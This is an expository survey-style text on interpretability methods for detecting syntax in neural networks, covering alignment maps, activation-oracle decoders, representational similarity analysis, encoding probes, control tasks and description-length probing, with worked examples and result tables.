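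### Matching any network to any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed that intervening on a network doesn't avoid this problem if the decoder is unrestricted, even though the network itself then has to produce the result.

Causal abstraction is a method for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. One example uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm first stores whether the names follow the order ABAB or ABBA, then uses this to choose the final name.

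To test the algorithm, a researcher trains an alignment map, an invertible function that converts the activations into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the stored order. The researcher copies those coordinates from one sentence into another, converts the result back into activations, and runs the rest of the network. The intervention succeeds if the network then gives the name that the algorithm would give after the same swap. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interventions that succeed.

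Researchers usually restrict the alignment map to linear functions. Sutter and colleagues proved that without any restriction, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
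- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third conditions make the result possible. Since every input has its own activations, a sufficiently complex map can identify the input, as a lookup table would. After the swap, the map can set the activations to values that make the network give the required answer. The map then computes the algorithm, and the network only turns the resulting activations into an output.

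The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone can find it from limited data. In practice, Sutter and colleagues found good maps quite easily. They used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task with the names. Non-linear maps reached almost perfect accuracy even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task at all and so don't meet the fifth condition. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained 410-million-parameter model.

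In a simpler task, one of the three algorithms stayed at about 50 per cent accuracy with every kind of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the maps being too small. More importantly, the map for the language model failed when the test sentences used names absent from the training data. Testing on new words is therefore an easy way to catch a decoder that has memorised its answers.

Hewitt and Liang had pointed out that a flexible enough probe can learn any task, and the theorem extends this point to interventions. Restricting maps to linear ones may lose little. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a variable in a pretrained language model that demonstrably affects the model's behaviour and has a non-linear representation. The circular representation of weekdays does not count as non-linear in this sense, because a linear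 map can isolate the plane it lies in.

### Language models that answer questions about activations

The largest decoders now in use are themselves language models. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer questions in ordinary English about the activations of another model, called the target. The decoder starts as a copy of the target. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder symbols, and after the decoder's second layer, the activations v from the target are added to the activations h at the placeholders:

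h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

This gives v the same length as h, so that activations from different layers have a similar influence. The decoder learned from about a million examples to answer questions about the target's instructions, classify texts, and predict the words before or after the ones whose activations it received.

The advantage is that one decoder can answer questions that would each need a separate probe. In one test, Karvonen and colleagues used models trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. The decoder identified the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used activations.

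A decoder with 8 billion parameters has more than 100,000 times as many weights as a structural probe, and it has already learned English grammar. It could find the head of "chef" by reconstructing the sentence from the activations and then parsing it. Researchers call this problem text inversion. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many apparent successes to text inversion, and adds that the decoder can sometimes answer from what it learned in training.

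*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested both explanations. The first test asked for facts such as the currency of a country named in the target's input. A decoder trained on activations from Llama 3.1 8B was right 64 per cent of the time, and so was the same language model when given the input text and no activations.

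They then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and gave only this reconstruction to an ordinary language model, which again averaged 64 per cent. The activations therefore contained enough of the text to explain the decoder's score, though this doesn't prove that the decoder achieved it by recovering the text.

In a third experiment, Li and colleagues separated what the target model had learned from what the decoder had learned. They invented people, each with a favourite food, sport and so on, and trained the target, the decoder or both on these people's biographies. The table gives the trained decoder's accuracy, averaged over six attributes.

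| Attributes of the made-up people | Which model learned them | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical of people with such names | Target | 33 |
| The same attributes, shuffled between people | Target | 4 |
| Invented words | Target | 0 |
| Invented words, at most ten per attribute | Target and decoder | 24 |
| Invented words, at most ten per attribute | Decoder | 27 |

The decoder did well only when it could guess an attribute from the name or had learned the possible answers itself. In the last row, the target had never encountered the invented words, so a decoder that output only what the target's activations encoded should have scored zero. Guessing among ten or fewer answers explains some of the 27 per cent score, but the invented words can only have come from the decoder.

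Karvonen and colleagues got a more positive result with their own version of the shuffled test. Their decoders had not learned the biographies either, but those based on open models answered about 14 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 5 per cent for a decoder without special training. With Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was 35 per cent. The decoders must have got some of this information from the activations. But the open target models answered over 80 per cent of the questions correctly when asked directly, so the decoders recovered only a small part of the information in the targets.

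An equivalent test for syntax would need a grammar that the target network has learned but the decoder has not, perhaps that of an artificial language. With English, a correct tree could always come from the decoder's own knowledge of English grammar.

Newer designs try to tie the decoder's output more closely to the activations. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) compresses the activations into a small set of concepts before the question is known and lets the decoder use only those concepts, which researchers can inspect. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests autoencoders that describe an activation in words and are trained on how well a second model can rebuild the activation from the description. This training ties the description to the activation, but a description that repeats the input text could also help the second model rebuild it.

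In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) addressed text inversion by changing the training questions. Another language model split the target model's written reasoning into two parts and wrote questions about the second part that were hard to answer from the text of the first. This and other changes raised their benchmark score from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance.

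They also found a simple way to filter out unreliable answers. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6 per cent of the time. When they sampled ten answers and kept only the cases in which at least eight agreed, 94.3 per cent were right, but only about a fifth of the cases remained. Agreement doesn't show where an answer came from, however, because a decoder that relies on its own knowledge may give the same wrong answer every time.

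The extra power of these decoders may not help at all with narrow questions. Bauer and colleagues further trained their decoders on a set of specific tasks about models' reasoning, and the decoders consistently did no better than simple linear probes.

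## Comparing similarities instead of decoding the tree

In 2019, Chrupała and Alishahi avoided complex decoders by comparing similarities between sentences. If a network encodes syntax, sentences with similar trees should tend to have similar vectors. A researcher can therefore measure how similar two sentences are, first from their vectors and then from their correct trees, and check whether the two measurements agree over many pairs. The method doesn't output a tree, so it needs neither a trained scorer nor a search.

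### Representational similarity analysis

The general method comes from neuroscience, where *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) introduced it under that name, usually shortened to RSA, to compare brain activity with computational models. A model's units don't match a brain scanner's channels one to one, so there is no obvious way to compare their values directly. But researchers can calculate how similar the responses to any two pictures are, both in the scanner data and in the model, and compare those similarities. Activations and syntax trees are even harder to match directly, because a tree has no coordinates.

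For a network and a set of sentences, RSA has four steps:

1. Run the sentences through the network and take one vector per sentence.
2. Calculate the similarity between every two vectors. Chrupała and Alishahi use the cosine, u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).
3. Calculate the similarity between every two trees.
4. Correlate the two lists of similarities, counting each pair once and leaving out the similarity of a sentence to itself.

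The result is a single number, the Pearson correlation. It is 1 if the two lists rise together in a straight line, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if one falls in a straight line as the other rises. Adding a constant to all the similarities in one list does not change the correlation. Plain RSA has no trained parameters, so it cannot learn to parse.

### Counting the fragments that two trees share

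For the third step, Chrupała and Alishahi used a tree kernel, a similarity score that Collins and Duffy (2001), in *Convolution Kernels for Natural Language*, had developed for parsing. It counts the fragments that two constituency trees have in common. A fragment is any connected part of a tree with more than one node, as long as it never splits a rule. If it includes one part of a phrase, it has to include the others too. The tree for "the apple" is a noun phrase with a determiner (D) and a noun (N), and it has six fragments:

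```
[D the]      [NP D N]          [NP D [N apple]]
[N apple]    [NP [D the] N]    [NP [D the] [N apple]]
```

[NP [D the]] is not a fragment, because it leaves out the noun. "The pear" also has six fragments and shares three of them with "the apple": [D the], [NP D N] and [NP [D the] N].

Listing fragments soon becomes impossible, because their number grows exponentially with the size of the tree. Collins and Duffy instead count them with a recursion over pairs of nodes. For a node a in one tree and a node b in the other, C(a, b) is the number of shared fragments that have a and b at the top:

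- If a and b have different rules below them, C(a, b) = 0.
- If they have the same rule and are directly above a word, C(a, b) = 1.
- If they have the same rule and are higher up, C(a, b) is the product of (1 + C) over their matching children.

The last line is a product because the choices at different children are independent. At each child, a fragment can stop, which is one option, or continue with any of the fragments shared there. The kernel K is the sum of C over all pairs of nodes. For "the apple" and "the pear", the determiners give 1, the nouns give 0 and the noun phrases give (1 + 1)(1 + 0) = 2, so K = 3. Comparing "the apple" with itself gives K = 1 + 1 + (1 + 1)(1 + 1) = 6.

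Large trees share more fragments simply because they have more. The normalised kernel corrects for this:

K′(T₁, T₂) = K(T₁, T₂) / √(K(T₁, T₁) · K(T₂, T₂)).

Every tree then has a similarity of 1 to itself, and the two phrases have a similarity of 3/√(6 · 6) = 0.5.

Collins and Duffy also found that, in their data, K was typically around 100 for two different trees but extremely large for two copies of the same tree, because identical trees share all their large fragments. To reduce this imbalance, they added a discount λ between 0 and 1, which multiplies C in the second and third cases of the recursion. A fragment made of m rules then counts as λᵐ instead of 1. With λ = 0.5, K is 0.5 + 0.5(1 + 0.5) = 1.25 for the two phrases and 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5(1 + 0.5)² = 2.125 for each phrase with itself. Their similarity rises to 1.25/2.125 = 0.59.

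The discount matters more for whole sentences. The two trees for "old men and women left" have the same depth and the same top constituents. If we add a part-of-speech tag above each word and replace the words with a placeholder, as Chrupała and Alishahi do for English so that shared words don't count, the similarity of the two trees is 0.11 at λ = 1 but 0.45 at λ = 0.5. At λ = 0.5, single tags make up about two thirds of what the trees share, and the tags are the same in both trees because the words are. A lower λ therefore makes the kernel compare structure less and parts of speech more.

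### A small correlation by hand

The table shows the calculation for four short sentences. For each pair, it gives the normalised kernel, with λ = 1 and the words replaced, next to an invented cosine for a network. The last column gives the cosine between the two sentences' word counts.

| Pair | Trees | Network | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs bark / Dogs chase cats | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
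| Dogs bark / The dogs bark | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Dogs bark / The dogs chase cats | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Dogs chase cats / The dogs bark | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Dogs chase cats / The dogs chase cats | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| The dogs bark / The dogs chase cats | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.58 |

The network's similarities have a correlation of 0.91 with those of the trees, but similarities based on word counts, which contain no syntax, still reach 0.74. Sentences that share structure often share words, so a high RSA score means little without comparing it with the score for word counts.

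In the first column, the kernel gives "Dogs chase cats" and "The dogs chase cats" a similarity of only 0.48, although they differ by one article. A noun phrase with a determiner uses a different rule from one without, so the two subjects share no fragment larger than a single tag.

### Adding a linear map

RSA compares whole representations, so it is a poor test for one property among many. Chrupała and Alishahi give sentence length as an example. A regression may predict length from a network's vectors almost perfectly, while the RSA score between the vectors and the lengths is low because the vectors also encode many other things.

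A theorem about linear CKA, which also compares two tables of similarities, helps explain the difference. One way to compare two representations is to give every sentence a random target value, fit a linear readout of these targets to each representation, and measure how well the two readouts agree. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) proves that linear CKA is this agreement averaged over all such random targets, suitably scaled. This average can be low even if the readouts agree perfectly on the one target that interests the researcher. The theorem doesn't strictly cover RSA with Pearson correlations and cosines, but the same reasoning probably applies.

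Chrupała and Alishahi therefore added a trained version, RSA-regress. It uses 200 extra sentences as reference points and describes every other sentence by two lists of 200 numbers. List a holds the cosines between the sentence's vector and the 200 reference vectors, and list b holds the normalised kernels between its tree and the 200 reference trees. A linear regression then predicts the second list from the first:

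b ≈ Ma + c.

The score is the correlation between predicted and true kernel values on sentences that the regression was not fitted to.

M has 200 × 200 = 40,000 weights, almost as many as the tagging probe, so RSA-regress is a linear probe with an unusual input and output. It avoids the obstacle to predicting trees because every sentence has 200 tree similarities, whatever its length. But because M is trained, it is again unclear how much the probe itself has learned.

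### Arithmetic with brackets

Chrupała and Alishahi first tried both methods on an artificial language in which the correct structure is beyond dispute. Its expressions use single digits, brackets, addition and subtraction, and only the last digit of each result is kept. In ((6+2)−(3+7)), for example, 6+2 gives 8, 3+7 gives 0, and the whole expression gives 8.

They trained three recurrent networks of the same design on different tasks. One computed the value of an expression and another the depth of its tree. The third translated expressions into prefix notation, which puts each operator before its arguments, as in (−(+62)(+37)). This task requires the most structure, because the network has to represent which parts belong to which operator. A fourth, untrained network had random weights. The test used each network's final vector for 2,000 expressions and for 200 more that served as reference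 points. The scores in the table are correlations, with λ = 0.5 for the trees.

| Network | Depth, diagnostic regression | Depth, RSA | Trees, RSA | Trees, RSA-regress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.80 | 0.23 | −0.33 | 0.63 |
| Trained on value | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| Trained on depth | 1.00 | 0.72 | −0.06 | 0.87 |
| Trained on prefix translation | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.96 |

The prefix network scores highest on both tree measures, as it should. The methods also give sensible results when the target is simply an expression's value. Diagnostic regression and RSA-regress both score 0.97 for the network trained on value, plain RSA scores 0.62, and all three score close to zero for the other networks.

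The untrained network's scores are harder to accept. Its vectors predict an expression's depth at r = 0.80, probably because even random weights mix every symbol into the final vector and deeper expressions contain more brackets. It also scores 0.63 on RSA-regress, slightly higher than the network trained to compute the expression's value. The trained network has to use the brackets to compute that value, but its final vector, the only one tested, doesn't have to retain them.

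The depth network also casts doubt on RSA-regress. The network scores 0.87 even though its task requires it to keep only one number per expression. It may have encoded more of the tree than it needed, but kernel values also depend on the trees' size and depth, so a regression may predict many of them from depth alone.

The untrained network scores −0.33 on plain RSA. Chrupała and Alishahi say this happens because most pairs of trees are very dissimilar while most pairs of random activations are quite similar. That can't be the full explanation, because a difference in overall level doesn't affect a correlation. Pairs with more similar activations must also tend to have less similar trees. Size is one possible cause. Two long expressions often end in a run of closing brackets, which could give them similar final vectors in an untrained network, while their large trees share few of their many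 fragments.

Because the untrained network's score is negative, Chrupała and Alishahi recommend judging plain RSA by the difference between the trained and untrained networks, which is 0.86 for the prefix network. For RSA-regress the difference is only 0.33, and they advise against subtracting there because the two networks may allow the same prediction for different reasons. Subtracting also has a drawback for plain RSA. Training a network to compute values raised its plain RSA score by 0.34 but slightly lowered its RSA-regress score. The two methods therefore give conflicting results on whether that network learned any tree structure, even though the language was designed to make the answer clear.

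### English sentences

For English, Chrupała and Alishahi used 2,002 sentences from a treebank of weblogs, emails, reviews and similar texts, with constituency trees annotated by hand. They compared three kinds of sentence vector. The first is a bag of words, which counts how often each word occurs. The second comes from InferSent, a recurrent network trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The third is the vector that the larger version of BERT produces for the special marker at the start of the sentence.

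| Sentence vector | RSA, λ = 0.5 | RSA-regress, λ = 0.5 | RSA, λ = 1 | RSA-regress, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.18 | 0.50 | −0.01 | 0.40 |
| InferSent, untrained | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| InferSent, trained | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| BERT, untrained, best layer | 0.14 | 0.53 | −0.07 | 0.52 |
| BERT, trained, best layer | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| BERT, trained, last layer | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.53 |

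Training raised every score, and BERT's scores peaked between layers 15 and 22 of 24, depending on the method and on λ. This is reasonable evidence that both networks learned something about syntax, but the absolute numbers are much less informative. A bag of words reaches 0.50 on RSA-regress although it records no word order or tree structure. Replacing the words in the trees does not prevent this, because the tags remain and can usually be predicted from the words. "The" indicates a determiner, and a question mark or a "which" suggests larger pieces of structure.

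The discount λ also changes the conclusion. On plain RSA, the bag of words has a small positive correlation at λ = 0.5 and none at λ = 1. This fits the kernel, which gives more weight to single tags when λ is low. A researcher who reported only λ = 0.5 would find syntax in every row of the table, but would find it only in the trained networks if they reported plain RSA at λ = 1. The results should include both values because neither is the correct one.

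A later paper by the same group offers a way to allow for the words. Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020), in *Analyzing Analytical Methods*, studied how speech models encode the sounds of a language, and worried that RSA might pick up a third kind of similarity instead. Their remedy starts with a regression that predicts the reference similarities from the suspected confound alone. They then add the network's similarities and measure by what share the squared error falls:

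partial R² = (error with confound only − error with confound and network) / (error with confound only).

In the example with the dogs, word counts are the confound, and adding the network's similarities removes about three quarters of the error that word counts leave. The invented network therefore contains much information about the trees that word counts don't capture. The same calculation on the English data would have been a better test than comparing 0.70 with 0.50.

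Chrupała and colleagues also point out that the pairs in RSA are not independent. A set of 2,002 sentences gives just over two million pairs, but each sentence appears in 2,001 of them. A significance test that treated the pairs as independent observations would make almost any correlation look statistically significant. For some of their own tests, they used each item in only one pair.

### What the cosine measures

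RSA has no trained parameters, but its result still depends on the similarity measure chosen for the vectors. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) cite Chrupała and Alishahi's study as one that relies on such measures, and show that the cosine between language model vectors often depends on very few coordinates. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.99 because they share a large first coordinate, and a cosine of 0 if that coordinate is removed.

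Something close to this happens in real models. In the eleventh of the smaller BERT's twelve layers, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the coordinate that contributed most and recalculated the cosines between random pairs of words. The new cosines explained less than 5 per cent of the variation in the old ones. The dominant coordinates tended to reflect a word's position or punctuation, and they mattered much less for the models' predictions than for the cosines. The effect was weak in early layers. Chrupała and Alishahi used the larger BERT and only the vector of its start marker, so these figures don't show how much the problem affected their results. The remedy, which is simple enough to use routinely, is to subtract each coordinate's mean and divide by its standard deviation before calculating similarities.

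Standardising the coordinates doesn't help if a property takes up only a small part of the representation. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes networks that compute two features of varying difficulty. Two networks that compute whether sums are odd or even can look less similar to each other than either does to a network that computes only simple linear features. A network might likewise depend heavily on syntax and still get a low RSA score because word meanings account for most of the variation in its vectors.

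High scores, in contrast, can hide differences. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) argues that two systems can get indistinguishable similarity scores even though their units are organised quite differently. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows that, for linear networks, RSA reliably reflects what networks compute only if other constraints leave a single possible table of similarities.

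### Which relation does the network encode?

Even a perfect correlation with the tree kernel would not show whether a network links "chef" to "was". The score pools every fragment of every tree, and no step in the method evaluates individual edges. The correlation also can't show that a network represents subjects well but relative clauses badly.

A different choice of reference representation recovers some of this detail. Lepori and McCoy (2020), in *Picking BERT's Brain*, replaced the tree kernel with several competing hypotheses about one relation. In "The doctors by the cars are ugly", the subject of "are" is "doctors", although "cars" is closer. If BERT's vector for the verb reflects its subject, then two such verbs should have similar vectors when their subjects are similar. Lepori and McCoy therefore represented each verb by its static word vector joined to that of a noun, and compared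 three choices of noun. Their artificial sentences allowed any noun in either position, and both nouns in a sentence were singular or both plural. These are the RSA scores for the last layer of the smaller BERT:

| Sentence type | Subject | Other noun in the sentence | Noun not in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctors by the cars are ugly | 0.524 | 0.478 | 0.440 |
| With a relative clause between subject and verb | 0.667 | 0.651 | 0.600 |

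The differences were small but appeared consistently over 100 random samples of 200 sentences. The absolute scores don't matter much because all three hypotheses share the same exaggeration, that the verb's vector consists of one verb and one noun. Similarly, the vectors of pronouns matched the noun they referred to better than another noun in the sentence, whichever noun came first.

Lepori and McCoy also tried to answer the question about subjects with an ordinary classifier. It had to predict whether a word was the subject from BERT's vector for the verb concatenated with the word's static vector. It did no better than always giving the most common answer. They take this as a sign that diagnostic classifiers may be unsuitable for such questions, but it probably failed because it was linear and so could not check whether the two vectors matched. A bilinear classifier would have been a fairer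 comparison.

This version of RSA examines one relation at a time and requires sentences built for the purpose, so it is better suited to testing a specific claim than to looking for a whole tree. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) applies a similar idea to more recent models, including Llama 2. In all four models it tested, two sentences with the same syntax but opposite meanings had more similar vectors than two with the same meaning but different syntax. People judged the pair with the same meaning to be more similar. This suggests that syntax strongly influences the vectors, though changing the syntax, such as from active to passive, usually also changes some of the words and their order.

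### From text to speech

The Tilburg group that developed RSA-regress later applied it to models of spoken language, which take sound waves rather than words as input. *Wave to Syntax* (Shen, Alishahi and colleagues, 2023) kept the original settings of λ = 0.5 and 200 reference sentences. It tested several speech models, including wav2vec2 and HuBERT, which learn by predicting hidden stretches of audio. The data were about 24,600 audiobook utterances and 27,500 spoken picture descriptions. An automatic parser produced the target trees, so they include its errors.

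The speech models' scores were highest in the middle layers and generally lower than BERT's. A large version of wav2vec2 that was further trained to transcribe speech came closest to BERT. Its size may not be the only reason, since its further training also used much more data than the smaller version's. In the models that learn from audio alone, scores dropped in the final layers, which have to predict properties of the sound. There was no such drop in FaST-VGS, which starts from a trained wav2vec2 with its last four layers reset and then learns to match speech with pictures.

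This time, Shen and colleagues centered their interpretation on comparing the speech models' scores with those of the bag of words. They concluded that most of the syntactic information in the models is tied to the words themselves and not abstract. This was a more cautious interpretation than the 2019 paper gave of similar numbers. Still, comparing two separate scores can't show how much of the information is independent of the words.

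### Predicting activations from features

Three years later, much of the same group approached that question in *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, May 2026). The paper introduces the Encoding Probe, a linear regression that predicts a network's activations from linguistic features instead of predicting features from activations. Its error is the unexplained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the features fail to predict.

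To measure what a group of features contributes, one removes it, refits the regression and sees how much the unexplained variance rises. In an invented example, all the features together leave 40 per cent unexplained. Without syntax the figure is 45 per cent, without word meanings 60, and without either 75. Syntax therefore contributes 5 points that the other features cannot supply, and word meanings contribute 20. Removing both adds 35 points, so the remaining 10 could come from either group. A diagnostic classifier for syntax could use this shared information, and its results would not show that the information might come from word meanings.

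The approach also distinguishes information that a probe can decode from information that makes up much of the representation. A classifier could still recover speech sounds with moderate accuracy from the top layers of a version of wav2vec2 trained to identify speakers. But removing the phonetic features from the Encoding Probe made hardly any difference in those layers, because speaker identity accounted for nearly all the variation.

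For syntax, Shen and colleagues compared the smaller BERT with two versions of wav2vec2. Each word's syntactic features were its part of speech, its dependency label, its depth in the tree, the depth of the whole tree, its position in the sentence and the sentence's length. A static word vector of 100 numbers represented its lexical content. The results were:

- Removing either group raised the unexplained variance in every model, so each group contributed something that the other could not.
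- Removing the word vectors raised it more than removing syntax, in all three models and at every layer.
- Both effects were larger in BERT than in the speech models, and larger in the wav2vec2 model trained for transcription than in the basic one.

The first result counts against the suspicion that syntactic scores reflect only the words. However, two of the six syntactic features, position and sentence length, are not really syntactic. Static word vectors contain almost no information about either, so some of the independent contribution of "syntax" may come from word order. Removing the two features separately would settle this.

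The second result depends on how many numbers describe each group of features. When Shen and colleagues compressed the word vectors to 25 numbers, the vectors kept on average only 57 per cent of their contribution to the basic wav2vec2 model, and with 10 numbers they kept 29 per cent. The researchers therefore advise caution in ranking different groups and put more trust in comparisons of the same group between models.

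The Encoding Probe also departs from the original goal, because its syntactic features don't determine the tree. They are simple labels and numbers for each word, like those that ordinary classifiers predict. A researcher could add a richer description, such as the 200 tree similarities of RSA-regress, but a linear regression would still miss any non-linear relation between that description and the activations. Shen and colleagues also stress that the method is observational. It can show that activations vary with syntactic features when the words are held constant, but not that the network uses those features to compute anything.

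## Measuring how much of the work the probe does

A probe that outputs correct trees may have read them from the activations or worked them out from the words, and its score is the same either way. To estimate how much the probe contributes, researchers retrain it on vectors or labels that they know reflect nothing the network has learned.

### Untrained networks and context-free vectors

A decoder given context-free vectors, such as a network's input vectors, can learn that articles depend on nouns, but not which noun a particular article belongs to. An untrained network is usually a much stronger baseline, because even random weights mix information from the rest of the sentence into each word's vector. For example, Hewitt and Manning's untrained layer scored 33 points higher on UUAS than ELMo's input vectors.

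A probe can score well even on an untrained network. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Pythia language models at many stages of training, starting with the random initial weights. One task used prompts such as "Lisa and Jane went to the store. Jane waited. Lisa gave the ring to", which should continue with "Jane". The probe had to predict whether the recipient was the first or second person named, using the model's final vector for the last word. It scored 0.928 on the 6.9-billion-parameter model before any training, where chance is 0.5.

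He and colleagues paired each prompt with one that used the same words but swapped the two people's roles, so counting words could not have solved the task. The random weights must have preserved enough about word order for the probe to use. After training, the probe's accuracy was about 1.00, so training can account for only the last 7 points. Agreement in simple phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet" gives much better evidence of learning, because the accuracy of the probe for the subject's number rose from 0.60 before training to 1.00 after it.

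It also matters which weights are random. At the start of training, all of Pythia's weights are random, including its input vectors, so a later gain may reflect knowledge of individual words as well as syntax. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained input vectors and put an untrained recurrent layer on top. This is the better baseline for trees because it holds knowledge about single words fixed.

Every baseline needs the same decoder as the network it is compared with. Hewitt and Liang's probes predicted each word's head without a tree search. ELMo's first layer led the untrained layer by 9.8 points with a bilinear probe, but by only 6.0 with a more flexible probe with one hidden layer. Using the flexible probe on ELMo and the bilinear probe on the untrained layer would have made the 6-point lead look twice as large.

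Hewitt points out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, an article about his work with Liang, that even a fair improvement over the baseline doesn't show how much the probe can do on its own. Testing that requires labels the network cannot have learned.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks replace the correct labels with random ones that stay the same for every occurrence of a word. No network can have learned these labels beforehand, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word from its vector and memorising its label.

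For tagging, each word in the vocabulary gets one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags drawn more often. Assigning heads requires a different method, because a position such as "the fourth word" doesn't exist in every sentence. Each word gets one of three rules at random: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word. Here are both control tasks for one sentence, with made-up random assignments.

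| Word | Correct tag | Control tag | Correct head | Control rule | Control head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | DT | VBD | dogs | Last word | cats |
| dogs | NNS | NN | chase | Itself | dogs |
| chase | VBP | IN | – | First word | the (first) |
| the | DT | VBD | cats | Last word | cats |
| cats | NNS | JJ | chase | First word | the (first) |

Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. These are the results for ELMo's first layer, in per cent:

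| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Tags, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Heads, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Heads, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Heads, bilinear with dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |

Hewitt and Liang discuss a selectivity of 16.7 for the bilinear probe with default settings, but their table lists that figure for the probe trained with dropout, which randomly switches off part of the probe's input. The default figure is 6.6, so the bilinear probe for heads is far less selective than the linear probe for tags.

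For tags, the hidden layer adds 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control task, so there is little reason to use it. The choice is harder for heads, where the hidden layer adds 3.3 points on the real task. Hewitt and Liang conclude that a bilinear function cannot extract some of ELMo's information about trees. But the probe with the hidden layer also scores 93.0 on the control task, so some of those 3.3 points may come from what the probe itself learned.

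Selectivity measures how well a probe can memorise, not how much it relied on memory in the real task. A selectivity below zero therefore doesn't mean that the probe memorised the real heads. The word "the", for example, has a different head in almost every sentence, so no fixed rule for it could find them all.

The difference can also hide the more useful comparison. The next table gives the two scores separately for three sets of vectors, each as real task / control task. (The scores for layer 1 differ slightly from those above.)

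| Vectors | Bilinear | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained recurrent layer | 79.9 / 84.2 | 86.5 / 95.5 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 89.7 / 83.0 | 92.5 / 93.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 84.5 / 78.3 | 89.5 / 88.1 |

Probes on both of ELMo's layers predict real heads more accurately than probes on the untrained layer, and random heads less accurately. Easier memorisation therefore can't explain ELMo's higher accuracy on real heads. Together, these results are stronger evidence than either that higher accuracy or the selectivity alone.

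The control task for heads tests more than memorisation, because the probe must also recognise the first and last words of a sentence to follow the rules. A network whose vectors contained little information about position would therefore get a low control score, and so a high selectivity, even with a probe that memorises easily.

The other weakness matters more for trees. In the example, the first "the" attaches to "cats", "cats" attaches back to it, and "dogs" attaches to itself. These edges don't form a tree, as Hewitt and Liang acknowledge. The task therefore tests whether a probe can choose edges, but not whether a decoder can build trees. The structural probe can't train on the task because the edges don't define tree distances.

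A control task for whole trees would need a rule that always produces a tree. The rule could give each word in the vocabulary a random number and make the word with the highest number in a sentence the root. It would then apply repeatedly to the words on the root's left and to those on its right. With the numbers 7, 2, 9 and 4 for "dogs chase small cats", "small" is the root, "dogs" and "cats" depend on it, and "chase" depends on "dogs". No language model has learned this grammar, but a decoder with a recurrent layer could memorise the numbers and build the trees itself. A high score would show that the decoder can do this.

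Hewitt and Liang found that dropout, then the most popular way to reduce a probe's capacity to memorise, did little for probes with hidden layers. Small hidden layers (10 units for tags, 50 for heads) and a penalty on large weights worked better. Training on fewer sentences also helped for tags, but it substantially lowered accuracy on real heads. Control tasks and probe complexity are still current concerns, and each has a section in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks.

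### Counting the bits

A probe's final accuracy doesn't show how hard the task was to learn. If the vectors have a clear structure, a probe may need only a few hundred examples, whereas it has to learn random tags one word at a time. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this difference by calculating how many bits it would take to send all the labels to someone who already has the vectors.

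In their online code, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. For the first block there is no trained probe yet, so each of the K possible labels costs log₂ K bits. Sender and receiver then train identical probes on the labels sent so far, and the sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so confident correct predictions are cheap. The total is

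L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | vectors in block i + 1).

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks, and the sum runs over all blocks after the first. The table shows an invented case with 16 tags and 800 words. For simplicity, every correct tag within a block gets the same probability.

| Words | Real tags: probability | Real tags: bits | Control tags: probability | Control tags: bits |
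|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1/16 | 400 | 1/16 | 400 |
| 101–200 | 1/2 | 100 | 1/8 | 300 |
| 201–400 | 0.9 | 30 | 1/2 | 200 |
| 401–800 | 0.9 | 61 | 0.9 | 61 |
| Total | | 591 | | 961 |

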